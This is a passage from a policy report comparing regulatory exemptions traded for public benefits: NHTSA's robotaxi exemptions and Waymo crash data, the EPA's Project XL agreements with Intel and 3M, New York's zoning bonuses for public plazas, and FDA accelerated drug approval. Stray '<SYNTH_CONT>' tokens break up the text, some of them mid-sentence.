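But ending the exemptions would also end the conditions attached to them. Waymo's cars keep their human controls and don't need an exemption, so NHTSA can't set exemption terms for them as it can for Zoox. For Waymo's cars, it relies on general crash reports and its power to order recalls. If a robotaxi without pedals also met every standard, NHTSA would have no more control over it than over Waymo's cars.

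New standards for automated driving could fill that gap. NHTSA is putting $5 million into a three-year project to help develop them, and Morrison expects the first by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The agency could cover the gap until then by keeping the exemption terms in force.

In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have raised the cap in steps from 2,500 vehicles to 100,000 a year for each manufacturer, but a similar Senate bill never reached a floor vote. The cap was still 2,500 when NHTSA approved Zoox.

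A low cap makes each robotaxi expensive to build, because the company must spread the design cost over a few thousand vehicles, but it also limits the damage from a bad design. Suppose each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year. About 1.2 people die on US roads per 100 million miles driven, so 2,500 robotaxis as dangerous as ordinary traffic would cause about 1.5 deaths a year. If they were twice as dangerous, they would cause about 1.5 extra deaths a year, compared with about 60 if there were 100,000 of them.

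Congress could tie a higher cap to safety results. A manufacturer might start with 2,500 vehicles and get permission for 10,000 after its vehicles had driven a set number of miles with fewer injuries than human drivers. NHTSA would have a reason to collect the evidence, and a safe company would not have to wait for another act of Congress to expand.

### Whether delay costs lives

Supporters of faster approval argue that every month of delay leaves more driving to humans, who get tired, drunk and distracted. The argument depends on automated cars being safer, and there now seems to be strong evidence that Waymo's are.

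The most recent large comparison is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Robotaxi companies have to report even minor bumps, which human drivers often don't report. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 159 of the 736 crashes involving any company's automated vehicles, including 64 in which a Waymo car was driving without a human.

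Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in the study period, against 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower, with 64 crashes instead of the roughly 200 expected at the human rate. Treating the 64 as a random count gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 59 to 75 per cent for the reduction. This rough calculation ignores differences between the cities and any mistakes in classifying the crashes. But the whole difference would disappear only if the researchers had missed about two-thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes.

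Earlier studies suggest the same. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 paper on automated driving systems, summarises a comparison of police-reported crashes and injuries over 7.1 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes another comparison, which used insurance claims.

| Comparison | Waymo's driverless miles | Result |
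|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes, in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* | 7.1 million | 55% fewer crashes, 80% fewer with injuries |
| Insurance claims, in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injuries |
| Police-reportable crashes, in IIHS | 50 million | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |

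Waymo employees co-wrote the two earlier studies, so the IIHS result is a useful outside check. The insurance study also compared Waymo with newer cars that have modern driver-assistance features. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of the comparison cars does not fully explain Waymo's advantage.

The IIHS figures could be biased in either direction. About half of all crashes involving human drivers are not reported to police, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). If some of those were serious enough to report, the study makes human drivers look safer than they are. However, robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers their injury figures because there are fewer people to injure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo also didn't operate driverless cars on freeways during the study period. Freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported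 crashes.

The argument about delay is about deaths, but none of the comparisons in the table covers them. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. Ordinary traffic would cause about 2.4 deaths over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison. Fewer crashes and injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but perhaps not in the same proportion.

Crash rates also leave out some harms. In July 2026 Morrison warned companies about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may cause a patient's death without hitting another vehicle.

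Even if robotaxis cut deaths by 68 per cent, delaying one exemption would cause few additional deaths. Under the earlier assumptions, a full fleet of 2,500 vehicles would save about one life a year, and only if its passengers would otherwise have used ordinary cars. Zoox's 105 vehicles would save one about every 23 years. The argument that delay causes deaths applies more strongly to policies that hold back automated driving as a whole, but these exemptions mostly concern mirrors, pedals and windshields, and Waymo built up its safety record without one.

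### One company's record and another's vehicle

Waymo's results reveal little about Zoox, which uses different software in a different kind of vehicle. The IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but could not calculate rates for either company because only Waymo's mileage was available. Without knowing how far Zoox's vehicles drove, it is impossible to tell whether 10 crashes is a good record.

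Another reason for caution is that Zoox's vehicles had a fault that no one could have found from Waymo's record. In July 2026, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles to update their software because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly in emergencies.

Within a year, NHTSA could have a reasonable idea of whether Zoox's vehicles crash less often than human drivers do in similar places. If its 105 vehicles each drove 50,000 miles that year, they would cover 5.25 million miles. At the human rate implied by the IIHS study, they would have about 21 police-reportable crashes. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about seven, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

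Showing that Zoox's death rate is below the average for human drivers would take far longer. By the rule of three, Zoox would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death. Its current fleet would take nearly 48 years to drive that far, while a fleet of 2,500 could do it in two years.

Outsiders can make these comparisons only if they know the mileage. IIHS wants a national reporting system that covers crashes and miles driven, because reading thousands of crash descriptions by hand will not work as fleets grow. NHTSA required Nuro to report its mileage every 90 days. The agency could require the same of every driverless fleet and publish the totals.

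## Project XL and flexible pollution rules

In 1995 the EPA started Project XL, short for "eXcellence and Leadership", an exemption programme with a stricter test than the equal-safety one that NHTSA applied to Zoox. A factory could depart from particular pollution rules only if it would do less environmental harm than it would by obeying them, which the agency called "superior environmental performance". The test required an estimate of how much the factory would have polluted without the exemption, and companies, regulators and environmental groups often disagreed about that.

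### What a site had to offer

President Clinton announced Project XL in March 1995. EPA's *Regulatory Reinvention (XL) Pilot Projects* (1995) invited proposals from factories, whole industries and government sites, and listed eight criteria. The agency planned to start about 50 projects within two years.

| Criterion | What the EPA looked for |
|---|---|
| Environmental results | Better results than under current and reasonably expected rules |
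| Cost savings | Lower costs, less paperwork or new economic opportunities |
| Stakeholder support | Backing from neighbours, local governments, environmental groups and others with a stake |
| Innovation | New methods, preferably ones that prevent pollution instead of treating it |
| Transferability | Lessons for other sites or for general rules |
| Feasibility | The technical and financial means to carry out the project |
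| Monitoring | Measurable goals, and results the public can understand |
| Risk shifting | No danger to workers and no unfair burden on any group |

Cost savings were a reason to choose a project but could not make up for extra pollution. They could help meet the first criterion only if the company spent the savings on further environmental improvements.

The EPA explained its test more fully in *Regulatory Reinvention (XL) Pilot Projects* (1997). A project first had to match a baseline, the pollution that would have occurred without Project XL. The EPA then judged whether the project did enough beyond that to count as superior. At this stage it could give credit for benefits its rules did not cover, such as parks or less noise. A park could therefore help a project qualify, but it could not make up for pollution above the baseline. A company could also trade one pollutant for another if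 it showed a clear net benefit to health and the environment.

Local people could take part in three ways. "Direct participants" helped to write the agreement, "commentors" gave their views from time to time, and the general public could read the documents. The direct participants and the company agreed at the start whether the group could veto the company's plan. The EPA would generally reject a project if the group used such a veto, but it kept the final decision. The EPA also offered up to $25,000 per project for outside experts, because few people living near a chip factory can check its emissions calculations. The company ran the process and could limit the number of participants.

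The company, the EPA and the state signed a Final Project Agreement, which was not legally binding. The enforceable limits went into a separate permit, rule or order. A company that broke a voluntary promise would not be fined, but the EPA could end the project and make the site follow the ordinary rules again.

### Permitted or actual emissions

Suppose the ordinary rules let a factory emit 100 tons of solvent vapour a year, but it emits only 40 because it has installed filters that the law does not require. A new cap of 70 tons would cut its permitted emissions by 30 per cent but let its actual emissions rise by 75 per cent.

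The EPA did not decide in 1995 which comparison to use. Its 1997 guidance set the baseline at current actual emissions or future permitted emissions, whichever was lower. Under that rule, this factory's baseline would be 40 tons and the new cap would fail. By then the agency had signed an agreement with Intel, and its talks with 3M had broken down.

### Intel in Chandler, Arizona

Intel began operating a new chip factory on a 720-acre site in Chandler in 1996. A typical Intel plant changes its process chemicals 35 to 40 times a year, according to the EPA's *Project XL Progress Report* (2001), and ordinary air permits can require a review for each change. Intel's Project XL agreement of November 1996 replaced these reviews with yearly caps for the whole site. As long as its total emissions stayed below the caps, Intel could change its equipment or even build another chip factory there without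 a new review. The EPA thought this might save the company 30 to 50 reviews a year.

The plant was too new to have past emissions, so the agency estimated what a conventional permit might have allowed. It assumed a permit for a "minor source", a site that emits too little to face the stricter federal requirements for major sources.

| Pollutant, tons a year | Conventional permit | Intel's cap | Actual emissions in 1999 |
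|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile organic compounds (vapours that help form smog) | Under 50 | 40 | 15.3 |
| Nitrogen oxides | Under 50 | 49 | 9.8 |
| Carbon monoxide | Under 100 | 49 | 6.2 |
| Particles | Under 70 | 5 | 0.8 |

The particle cap was more than 90 per cent below the hypothetical permit, but it would have let actual emissions rise sixfold. The cap on nitrogen oxides was barely below the permit and five times what the plant emitted.

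Intel also promised not to let its emissions of organic vapours and toxic chemicals rise faster than its production. By 1999 it emitted 74 per cent less organic vapour per unit of production than in 1997. However, the agreement measured production as the area of silicon processed divided by the width of the smallest transistor. A move from 0.35-micron to 0.25-micron transistors would therefore lower measured emissions per unit by 29 per cent, even if the plant emitted just as much per square inch of silicon. This could explain all of the 16 per cent fall in toxic emissions per unit, but only part of the fall in organic vapours.

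The commitments on water and waste went further beyond the law, which set no comparable requirements. In 1999 Intel sent water equal to 61 per cent of its fresh supply for treatment and reuse, against a goal of 55 per cent. It recycled 67 per cent of its solid waste, also above its goal. Intel had promised to use only treated wastewater for its cooling towers and landscaping, but the parties lowered this goal to 95 per cent after Intel found that meeting it would require expensive new equipment. Intel then reached 98 per cent. These savings matter in a desert city, but the EPA did not estimate how much water Intel would have saved anyway.

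Some of Intel's other promises had little to do with air permits. It kept factory buildings at least 1,000 feet from homes, when the city required about 56, and donated 2,060 computers in 1999. Intel already had a policy of donating computers, so the agreement probably accounted for few of these.

The parties renewed the deal in November 2001. EPA's *Renewal of Final Project Agreement* (2001) raised the cap on organic vapours from 40 to 49 tons to leave room for expansion, which removed nearly all of the cap's advantage over a conventional permit. It also doubled the particle cap to 10 tons, but made the caps on sulphuric acid and phosphine, a toxic gas, much tighter. The new recycling goals were 60 per cent each for solid and hazardous waste, and 70 per cent for other chemical waste. Intel had exceeded all three in 1999, so it could recycle less than before and still meet them.

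Intel calculated its own emissions from the materials it used, following formulas in the air permit. It published the results every quarter, and a team of residents and officials reviewed them. Anyone could use the reports to check whether Intel had kept its promises, but not whether those promises were demanding enough.

### 3M in Hutchinson, Minnesota

3M's largest US factory, in Hutchinson, Minnesota, employed about 2,000 people and made adhesive and magnetic tape. The company was leaving the magnetic-tape business and wanted to bring in new products without amending its permits each time. According to Thorvig's *Overview of 3M Hutchinson MinnesotaXL Permit* (1996), it sought relief from air-permit requirements, toxic-emission standards, hazardous-waste rules, and emergency planning and reporting duties. In return, 3M would keep the site's emissions below fixed caps and install the best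 achievable controls on its largest sources of organic vapours, according to the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Outline for Revised Final Project Agreement* (1996).

The proposed cap on those vapours was 4,500 tons a year. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that this was not a real reduction. The project's analysis assumed that ordinary permits would allow the existing equipment to emit 3,278 tons, and the cap added 1,222 tons for new equipment. But 1,810 of the 3,278 tons were for the magnetic-tape plant that 3M was going to close, and NRDC (1996) argued that a company could not normally transfer an old plant's allowance to new equipment. Without that plant, the allowance for existing equipment would be 1,468 tons, about a third of the cap.

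NRDC also calculated that 3M could triple its toxic emissions, and could replace less toxic chemicals with more toxic ones as long as the total weight stayed below the cap. An EPA official raised a similar concern about crediting reductions by weight. In a memo published with the EPA team's meeting papers, she warned that a plant might offset ten pounds of benzene, which causes cancer, by controlling ten pounds of methane.

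The EPA wanted to regularly compare the plant's actual emissions with what they would have been under the ordinary rules, and called this an "actuals to actuals" test. The test would assume that 3M would have made the same amount of tape in either case, so the company could expand. It would also assume that 3M would have kept running any pollution controls it had installed voluntarily, so 3M could not use them to offset new pollution.

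Minnesota's regulators preferred to compare actual emissions with 90 per cent of what the rules allowed. The factory in the earlier example, which emits 40 tons but is allowed to emit 100, could raise its emissions to 90 tons and still pass the state's test. At the same level of production, it would fail the EPA's test if it emitted more than 40 tons.

Thirty people from 3M, the two agencies and a state advisory committee met for a day in July 1996. *Meeting Summary* (Ronchak, 1996) records that they all wanted the permit to require superior performance but could not agree on what counted as superior. Nine days later, *Letter from Andrew Ronchak to Fred Hanson* (Ronchak, 1996) offered the 90 per cent test as a compromise and asked the EPA to reply by the next afternoon. The parties never reached a final agreement.

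In *Reinventing Environmental Regulation*, Marcus, Geffen and Sexton describe other problems besides the baseline: clashes of personality and organisational culture, and changes in 3M's business. They found similar disputes over superior performance in the negotiations with Intel, Merck and Weyerhaeuser, but those companies still reached agreements.

In its 1997 guidance, the EPA generally refused to credit past voluntary controls against the baseline, because they could become "a bank account from which a company could draw". The agency was right about the effect on neighbours, who would breathe more pollution if 3M used its past reductions to offset higher emissions. But the policy put companies that acted early at a disadvantage. A company planning to apply would do better to delay installing a new filter until it had an agreement, and one that had already installed the cheap filters would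 have to find more expensive improvements. The EPA tried to reduce this disadvantage by counting past leadership at the second stage of its test and by allowing exceptions in "outstanding site-specific circumstances".

The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency told state legislators that it had no environmental results to report from 3M. It also said that the new guidance greatly limited a programme meant to set a goal stricter than existing regulation and let companies work out how to reach it.

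### Waiving rules without a statute

Minnesota had passed a law authorising its part of the 3M experiment, but Congress never passed one for Project XL. Where a project would break a federal rule, the EPA at first planned to rely mainly on its discretion not to enforce the rule. Like Upstart's no-action letter, this gave companies only limited protection, because US pollution laws often let private citizens sue violators.

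3M's request was especially awkward because it covered air-pollution rules for hazardous waste that the EPA had adopted to protect health. The agency's lawyers advised that replacing them with a site-wide programme was "legally defensible, albeit highly risky", according to the memo in the EPA papers. The EPA was also defending one of those rules in court, and its arguments for 3M might have weakened that defence.

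By 1997 the EPA preferred permits, existing waiver powers and rules written for a single site. A site-specific rule protects a company much better than a promise not to prosecute, but it can't override a statute. The EPA acknowledged this limit, though it wrote that statutes had generally not been "a real barrier" to good projects. It had approved only three projects at the time, and that count could not include companies that never applied because of the legal risk.

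### What the agreements cost

The EPA took more than five years to start the 50 projects it had planned to start in two. It had 28 under way in August 2000 and announced in January 2001 that it had reached its target. Many of the projects were therefore still too new to have produced results. The agency later stopped accepting proposals.

The EPA had hoped to negotiate each agreement within six months of accepting a proposal. Intel submitted its proposal in June 1995 and signed almost 17 months later. 3M's local stakeholder group also began meeting in June 1995, and 14 months later the parties were still arguing over how to define success.

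In 1995 the EPA estimated that writing a proposal would take 150 hours and cost $8,550, but negotiating an agreement cost far more. For *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations*, Blackman and Mazurek (1999) surveyed companies and EPA regional offices involved in 11 projects. The final report on the research, *The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL* by Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues, gives an average cost of $350,000 for the facility and $110,000 for the regional office. At that rate, 50 agreements would cost $23 million and a thousand $460 million, not counting the time of EPA headquarters, state officials or volunteers.

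About half of the cost came from dealing with the EPA's regional offices and getting final approval from headquarters. Talks with local stakeholders, which many people blamed for the cost, accounted for only about a fifth. Companies and officials most often complained of unclear guidelines on superior performance and poor coordination within the agency. The survey took place in 1998, and later projects may have been cheaper because the EPA simplified its process in 1999.

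Better management would solve only part of the problem. Every project in the more expensive group either covered several facilities or, like Intel's, replaced repeated air-permit reviews with a cap. None of the cheaper projects sought that kind of waiver. The EPA had created the programme to test ambitious ideas, and these were the most expensive to negotiate. High fixed costs also favour large companies, which can spread them over more sales.

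Krupnick and colleagues also used an economic model to study the effect on competitors. If an exemption lets an inefficient company take customers from an efficient one, the industry's profits can fall by more than consumers gain. Extending the exemption to every company may not solve this, and it gives companies less reason to pay for the first agreement, since they could wait and copy it.

### What reached the general rules

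The EPA defended Project XL on the grounds that it existed to improve national regulation, so the effects at 50 sites were only part of its value. For example, Intel combined most of its routine environmental reports into one format and published them online, and the EPA encouraged later projects to do the same. The agency also used the programme to explore self-certification, in which a facility reports its own compliance, which may reduce the checking officials need to do.

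Of Project XL's experiments, site-wide caps had the clearest parallel in a general rule. In December 2002, the EPA began letting large plants make changes under a ten-year cap without the usual federal review of major modifications. The agency had also tested flexible permits outside Project XL, so Intel's agreement was only partly responsible for the rule. Companies did not have to negotiate a baseline, because the rule set the cap at a plant's past actual emissions plus a small margin. Most owners could choose any two consecutive years from the previous ten to represent those emissions, so a factory that had since cut its pollution voluntarily could still get a cap based on its dirtier years. This was close to the credit that 3M had wanted.

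## New York's trade of zoning limits for public spaces

New York City's 1961 zoning resolution let developers exceed the limit on floor space if they provided a plaza or arcade open to the public. The EPA could end a failed Project XL agreement and make the factory follow the ordinary rules again, but New York can't easily take back an exemption that has become extra storeys. The floor-space limit protects daylight and prevents overcrowding, so exceeding it is rarely dangerous. But the programme has run for 65 years, long enough for researchers to check what the public got in return.

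### How the bonus worked

New York limits a building's floor area ratio, which is its total floor space divided by the area of its site. At a ratio of 15, a building on a 20,000-square-foot site can have 300,000 square feet of floor space, in 15 storeys covering the whole site or 30 covering half of it.

In the densest districts, each square foot of plaza earned ten extra square feet of floor space, and each square foot of arcade earned three, according to Kayden's *Zoning for Dollars* (1991). In medium-density districts, a square foot of plaza earned four, according to Kiefer's *Privatizing Creation of the Public Realm* (2001). Kiefer notes that little in the historical record explains how the city chose these ratios.

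Developers had a right to the bonus if their plans met a few minimal standards. No official had to decide whether a particular plaza was worth having, so the city avoided the long negotiations that made Project XL so expensive. More than two-thirds of the major office buildings that went up between 1963 and 1975 received a bonus.

### What one building gained

825 Third Avenue, an office building in Midtown Manhattan, has had 39,411 square feet of floor space beyond its normal zoning limit since 1969, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the City’s Oversight over Privately Owned Public Spaces* (2017). At ten square feet of extra floor space per square foot of plaza, that would require a plaza of about 3,940 square feet.

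A later deal at Columbus Circle suggests what the extra space was worth. In 1985 the developer Boston Properties agreed to pay $455 million for a publicly owned site there. The price would fall by up to $57 million if planners refused the company a bonus for improving the subway station next door, and the station work would cost another $35 million to $40 million. Kayden infers that the bonus was worth at least $92 million to $97 million to the company, or $205 to $216 for each extra square foot, after construction costs.

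At $205 a square foot, the extra space at 825 Third Avenue would have been worth about $8.1 million in 1980s prices. If the plaza cost $100 a square foot to build, which is only an assumption, the owner would have spent about $394,000 on it, or a twentieth of what the space was worth. The plaza would have had to cost more than $2,050 a square foot to cancel out the gain. Space on Third Avenue may have been worth less than at Columbus Circle, but even at a quarter of the price, it would have been worth five times the assumed cost of the plaza. These figures leave out the plaza's upkeep and any rent the owner lost on the ground floor.

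Kayden has a formula for setting a less generous bonus:

*bonus per square foot of plaza = (cost of a square foot of plaza ÷ value of an extra square foot of building) × conversion factor × incentive factor*

The conversion factor adjusts for the difference between rentable floor space and the floor space that zoning counts. The incentive factor gives the developer a reason to take part. In this example, with a conversion factor of 1, half a square foot of extra building would pay for a square foot of plaza. Doubling that to attract the developer would bring the bonus to about one square foot, a tenth of what the city gave.

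### The census of 2000

Kayden, the city planning department and the Municipal Art Society, a civic group, published the first full list of the public spaces in 2000. They compiled it by searching the streets and the files of several agencies. They counted 503 spaces at 320 buildings, covering about 3.5 million square feet. Developers had built 16 million square feet of extra floor space in return for providing them.

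Kayden graded each space by watching how people used it, interviewing users and considering how people might use it.

| Grade | Who uses the space |
|---|---|
| Destination | People from outside the neighbourhood |
| Neighbourhood | People from the building and the surrounding three blocks |
| Hiatus | Passers-by who stop briefly |
| Circulation | Pedestrians taking a shorter or more sheltered route |
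| Marginal | Almost nobody |

Kayden judged 41 per cent of the spaces to be marginal, according to *What Are POPS?*, a page by Advocates for Privately Owned Public Space, the group that Kayden founded. Of 167 plazas under the original 1961 rules, 63 per cent were marginal and only 1 per cent were destinations. About half of all the buildings appeared to be breaking their terms.

The grades measure use, so they may undervalue some plazas. An empty plaza still lets daylight reach the street, which was one of the aims of the 1961 rules. But a row of empty plazas can make a street less pleasant, and Kiefer gives Sixth Avenue in Midtown as an example.

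Most of the spaces probably would not have existed without the bonus, though a few might have. The Seagram Building on Park Avenue opened with a large plaza in 1958, before the city offered any reward for one. The bonus couldn't direct spaces to the places that most needed them. Developers wanted extra floor space where rents were high, so most of the plazas are in a few parts of Manhattan, and none are in the Bronx or Staten Island.

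### What better design rules fixed

The 1961 rules did not require seats, plants or a sign telling people they could come in. Many developers legally collected the bonus by paving the ground around their buildings. In a 1975 report, the City Planning Commission complained of "unadorned and sterile strips of cement".

The city tightened the rules for most commercial areas in 1975 and for residential plazas in 1977. It drew partly on the work of William H. Whyte, who had filmed New Yorkers to learn how they used public spaces. The new rules for commercial plazas required seating, trees, lighting, identifying signs, and shops or services along at least half of the building's frontage on the plaza. The chair of the planning commission had to certify the design, and the developer had to record its obligations in a legal document and post a bond to secure the upkeep.

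These rules worked fairly well. Kayden rated the plazas that followed considerably higher than the earlier ones. In 2007 the city added more detailed standards and required owners to report regularly on their compliance. It has also reduced the floor space it grants in return. In the special Midtown district, developers now get six square feet of floor space for each square foot of plaza, and the total bonus can't exceed the area of the site, according to the New York City Planning Commission's *Floor Area Bonus for Public Plazas*.

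But the owners of older buildings kept their bonuses and their old terms. In 2016, the comptroller's auditors found that nearly half of the 333 sites dated from before 1977 and that 151 did not have to display a sign. The planning department told the auditors that it could not require signs at the older sites without a new local law.

### The 2017 audit

The auditors visited all 333 sites and found that 182, or 55 per cent, did not meet their terms. At 825 Third Avenue, two restaurants had fenced off parts of the plaza for their customers, one of them since at least 2007. The owner of 101 Barclay Street had received relief from height and setback rules in return for a public lobby, but guards stopped the auditors there and said the lobby had been closed to the public for at least 15 years. At 410 East 58th Street, a hotel lobby stood on the site of the plaza, and the owner still had the 15,226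 extra square feet granted in 1974 in return for the plaza.

The 55 per cent figure includes small breaches, such as a missing litter bin, as well as large ones, such as a locked gate. Some breaches may have been temporary. City inspectors later visited six of the sites that the auditors had discussed with them and confirmed a breach at only three.

The auditors found that the buildings department inspected a space only after a complaint. Few people complain about losing a plaza they never knew was public. In four and a half years, the department inspected 58 sites and none of the other 275. When someone complained that a plaza was closed on weekends, an inspector went on a Monday and found it open. Over the four and a half years, the department cited ten sites, whose owners paid a total of $50,600 in fines.

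The standard fine was $4,000. If the extra space at 825 Third Avenue rented for $50 a square foot a year, it would bring in about $5,400 a day, more than the fine.

### A permanent gain and a benefit that needs checking

The extra floors earn rent whether or not the city inspects the plaza. The plaza helps the public only while its gates are open, its benches are in good repair and its guards let people in. The owner pays for all of this and gets little in return, and might be able to rent the same ground to a restaurant. A popular plaza also costs more to clean and guard. Kiefer reports that newer spaces were more likely to be out of compliance, partly because they had more requirements to meet and partly because more people used them.

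The city could have made the owner's gain depend on whether the public benefited. For example, it could have charged a yearly fee for the extra floor space and waived it whenever an inspector found the plaza open and in good condition. Owners would then have had a reason to invite inspectors. NHTSA has this kind of power over Zoox's robotaxis because their exemption is temporary.

New York tried more inspections instead. In 2017, the buildings department refused to inspect every site, saying that this would be a change of policy. The city then passed a law requiring inspections of every space by June 2019 and at least once every three years after that, according to intro.nyc. The law also requires signs telling people that they can call 311 to complain, according to American Legal Publishing. In November 2017, before the first inspection deadline, the comptroller's office revisited 34 of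 the 182 sites and found that 32 were still failing, as The Real Deal reported in *Audit finds that property owners still aren’t abiding by public space rules* (2017).

The law increased enforcement at first. The New York City Department of Buildings' *Local Law 116 of 2017 Annual Report* (2019) recorded 113 violations issued that year, compared with 18 in the whole period that the auditors had studied. The department's *Local Law 116 of 2017 Annual Report* (2023) recorded enforcement action on only 48 complaints that year. Owners could have been behaving better, or inspectors could have been missing more violations. The 2023 report doesn't show which, because it counts complaints rather than the share of spaces that meet their terms.

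Complaints about access continue. In WNYC's *New York City has hundreds of privately owned public spaces*, Wade Phillips, who posts online as "Lord of Bench", said that guards had unlawfully told him to leave such a space in Midtown. He now visits others to see whether they are really public. In August, the non-profit New Yorkers for Parks (2026), the city comptroller and other officials wrote to the buildings department, asking it to make sure that owners could not treat penalties as a cost of doing business.

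### Benefits that do nothing for the neighbours

A plaza eases some of the crowding that a larger building causes. If each office worker takes up 200 square feet, the extra space at 825 Third Avenue holds about 200 people, and the plaza gives them somewhere to walk. Kayden calls such a plaza a related amenity. Other cities began to accept unrelated amenities, such as day care in Seattle and job training in Hartford, Connecticut. Critics objected that people near the larger buildings would lose daylight while the benefits went to the city as a whole.

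Kayden defends these trades. If one city grants bonuses for plazas and another grants them for 1,000 cheap homes, two theatres and five day-care centres, he sees no reason to consider the second city's choice less valid, since governments constantly choose between different public goods. But he wants governments to disclose the terms fully and spread the benefits and burdens fairly. His argument is persuasive when a city trades away daylight, because the people who lose it can vote in city elections and most of them could gain from the homes. It is weaker for catastrophic risks from AI, because a catastrophe could harm people who have no vote in the matter.

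### Limits on what a government can demand

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Since 1987, the Supreme Court has used this rule to limit what officials can demand in return for a building permit.

The first case concerned Pat and Marilyn Nollan, who wanted to replace a 521-square-foot beach bungalow in California with a house three times the size. The state's coastal commission would allow it only if they let the public walk along their beach. The commission argued the house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The court ruled 5 to 4 that a path along the sand did nothing for people who had lost that view. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the commission could have refused the permit to protect the view, or required a public viewing spot on the Nollans' land. A condition had to serve the same purpose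 as refusing the permit would, a link the court called an "essential nexus".

Three later cases extended the rule.

| Case | What officials wanted | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) | Land for a flood-control greenway and a cycle path from a shop owner who wanted to expand | The demand must also be roughly proportional to the harm from the project |
| *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) | Payment for work on public wetlands elsewhere | Both tests apply to demands for money, and when officials refuse a permit because the applicant says no |
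| *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) | A traffic fee of $23,420 for a permit to build a home | Conditions set by legislation are not exempt from the tests |

The Supreme Court has not decided whether these tests apply to a voluntary zoning bonus. Kayden argued after the Nollan case that they should not, because a developer who dislikes the offer can still build up to the ordinary limit. But Scalia had good reason to worry about such offers, because a city that can trade exemptions for public benefits may set its limits lower than it needs to so that it has more to trade. If planners think a ratio of 15 is right, they could set it at 12 and require public spaces in exchange for the other three. An AI regulator could do the same by adopting a safety test it considers unnecessary and waiving it for companies that promise local jobs.

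The tests therefore limit what a government can demand from applicants but set no minimum. Suppose a bonus is worth $8 million to a developer and does $3 million of harm to the neighbours. Under *Dolan*, a city would have trouble justifying a demand for $6 million of public works to offset that harm. If it asks for only a $400,000 plaza, the developer has no reason to sue, and the neighbours can't use *Dolan* to demand a better one.

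Neighbours have to look for other legal grounds. In 1987 the Municipal Art Society and several individuals persuaded a New York judge to cancel the Columbus Circle sale. The judge held that the city had in effect sold a zoning bonus for $57 million in cash, although the zoning text allowed that bonus only in return for improvements to an adjacent subway station. Kayden thinks the judge misread the deal, because the $57 million was part of the price of the land. But he doubts that planners appointed by the mayor could have judged the bonus fairly when refusing it would have cost the city that much.

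The society won because the zoning text specified the only benefit the city could accept. The same argument would probably have failed in the Greenwich Street district of Lower Manhattan, where the text let developers pay cash for a bonus.

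## Drug approvals that trade evidence or review time for public benefits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers drug companies two bargains. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug before showing that it helps patients, provided the company runs a trial to find out. The company can lose the right to sell the drug if the benefit never appears, whereas a New York developer keeps its extra floors even if the plaza it built in exchange closes. A voucher gives a company a faster review in return for something the government wants, such as a treatment for a tropical disease or, since 2025, lower prices and more American factories.

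### Selling a drug before the final trial

To get ordinary approval, a company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better, which can take years. In 1992 the FDA began approving some drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that probably predicts such a benefit but isn't one itself. In cancer, a common surrogate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink. A drug that shrinks tumours may still fail to prolong life if the cancer grows back or the drug is toxic.

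After approval, the company must run a confirmatory trial to check whether the drug benefits patients. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw its approval.

The agency therefore postpones part of the evidence instead of giving it up. The benefit is also closely related to the rule. The evidence requirement protects patients from useless or harmful drugs, while early sale may help people with the same disease who can't wait for the final trial. The people who take the risk are mostly the ones who stand to gain, and they can refuse the drug.

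### What the later trials found

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) traced 129 approvals from 2013 to 2023, counting a drug twice if the FDA had approved it for two cancers. Forty-six of these dated from 2013 to 2017, which gave the companies more than five years to finish their confirmatory trials.

In those trials, 20 of the 46 drugs (43 per cent) helped patients live longer or improved their quality of life. Another 19 did neither, and seven had no results yet. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 (63 per cent) to regular approval, so at least nine had received it without showing a clinical benefit. Ten approvals had been withdrawn.

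The FDA converted 48 of the 129 approvals over the whole decade. *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research, lists the evidence the agency relied on.

| Evidence for regular approval | Share of the 48 conversions |
|---|---|
| Patients lived longer | 40% |
| Patients went longer before dying or their cancer getting worse | 44% |
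| Tumours shrank, with data on how long the effect lasted | 10% |
| Tumours shrank | 4% |
| The confirmatory trial was negative | One drug |

About 60 per cent of the conversions were therefore not based on evidence of longer survival. Some of these decisions are defensible. Keeping a tumour from growing may spare a patient pain or harsher treatment, and longer survival is hard to show when patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug. But in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) describe the link between measures such as tumour growth and survival or quality of life as weak to moderate. Edward Cliff, senior author on the 2024 study, says that once the FDA converts an approval, it loses much of its leverage and finds it harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

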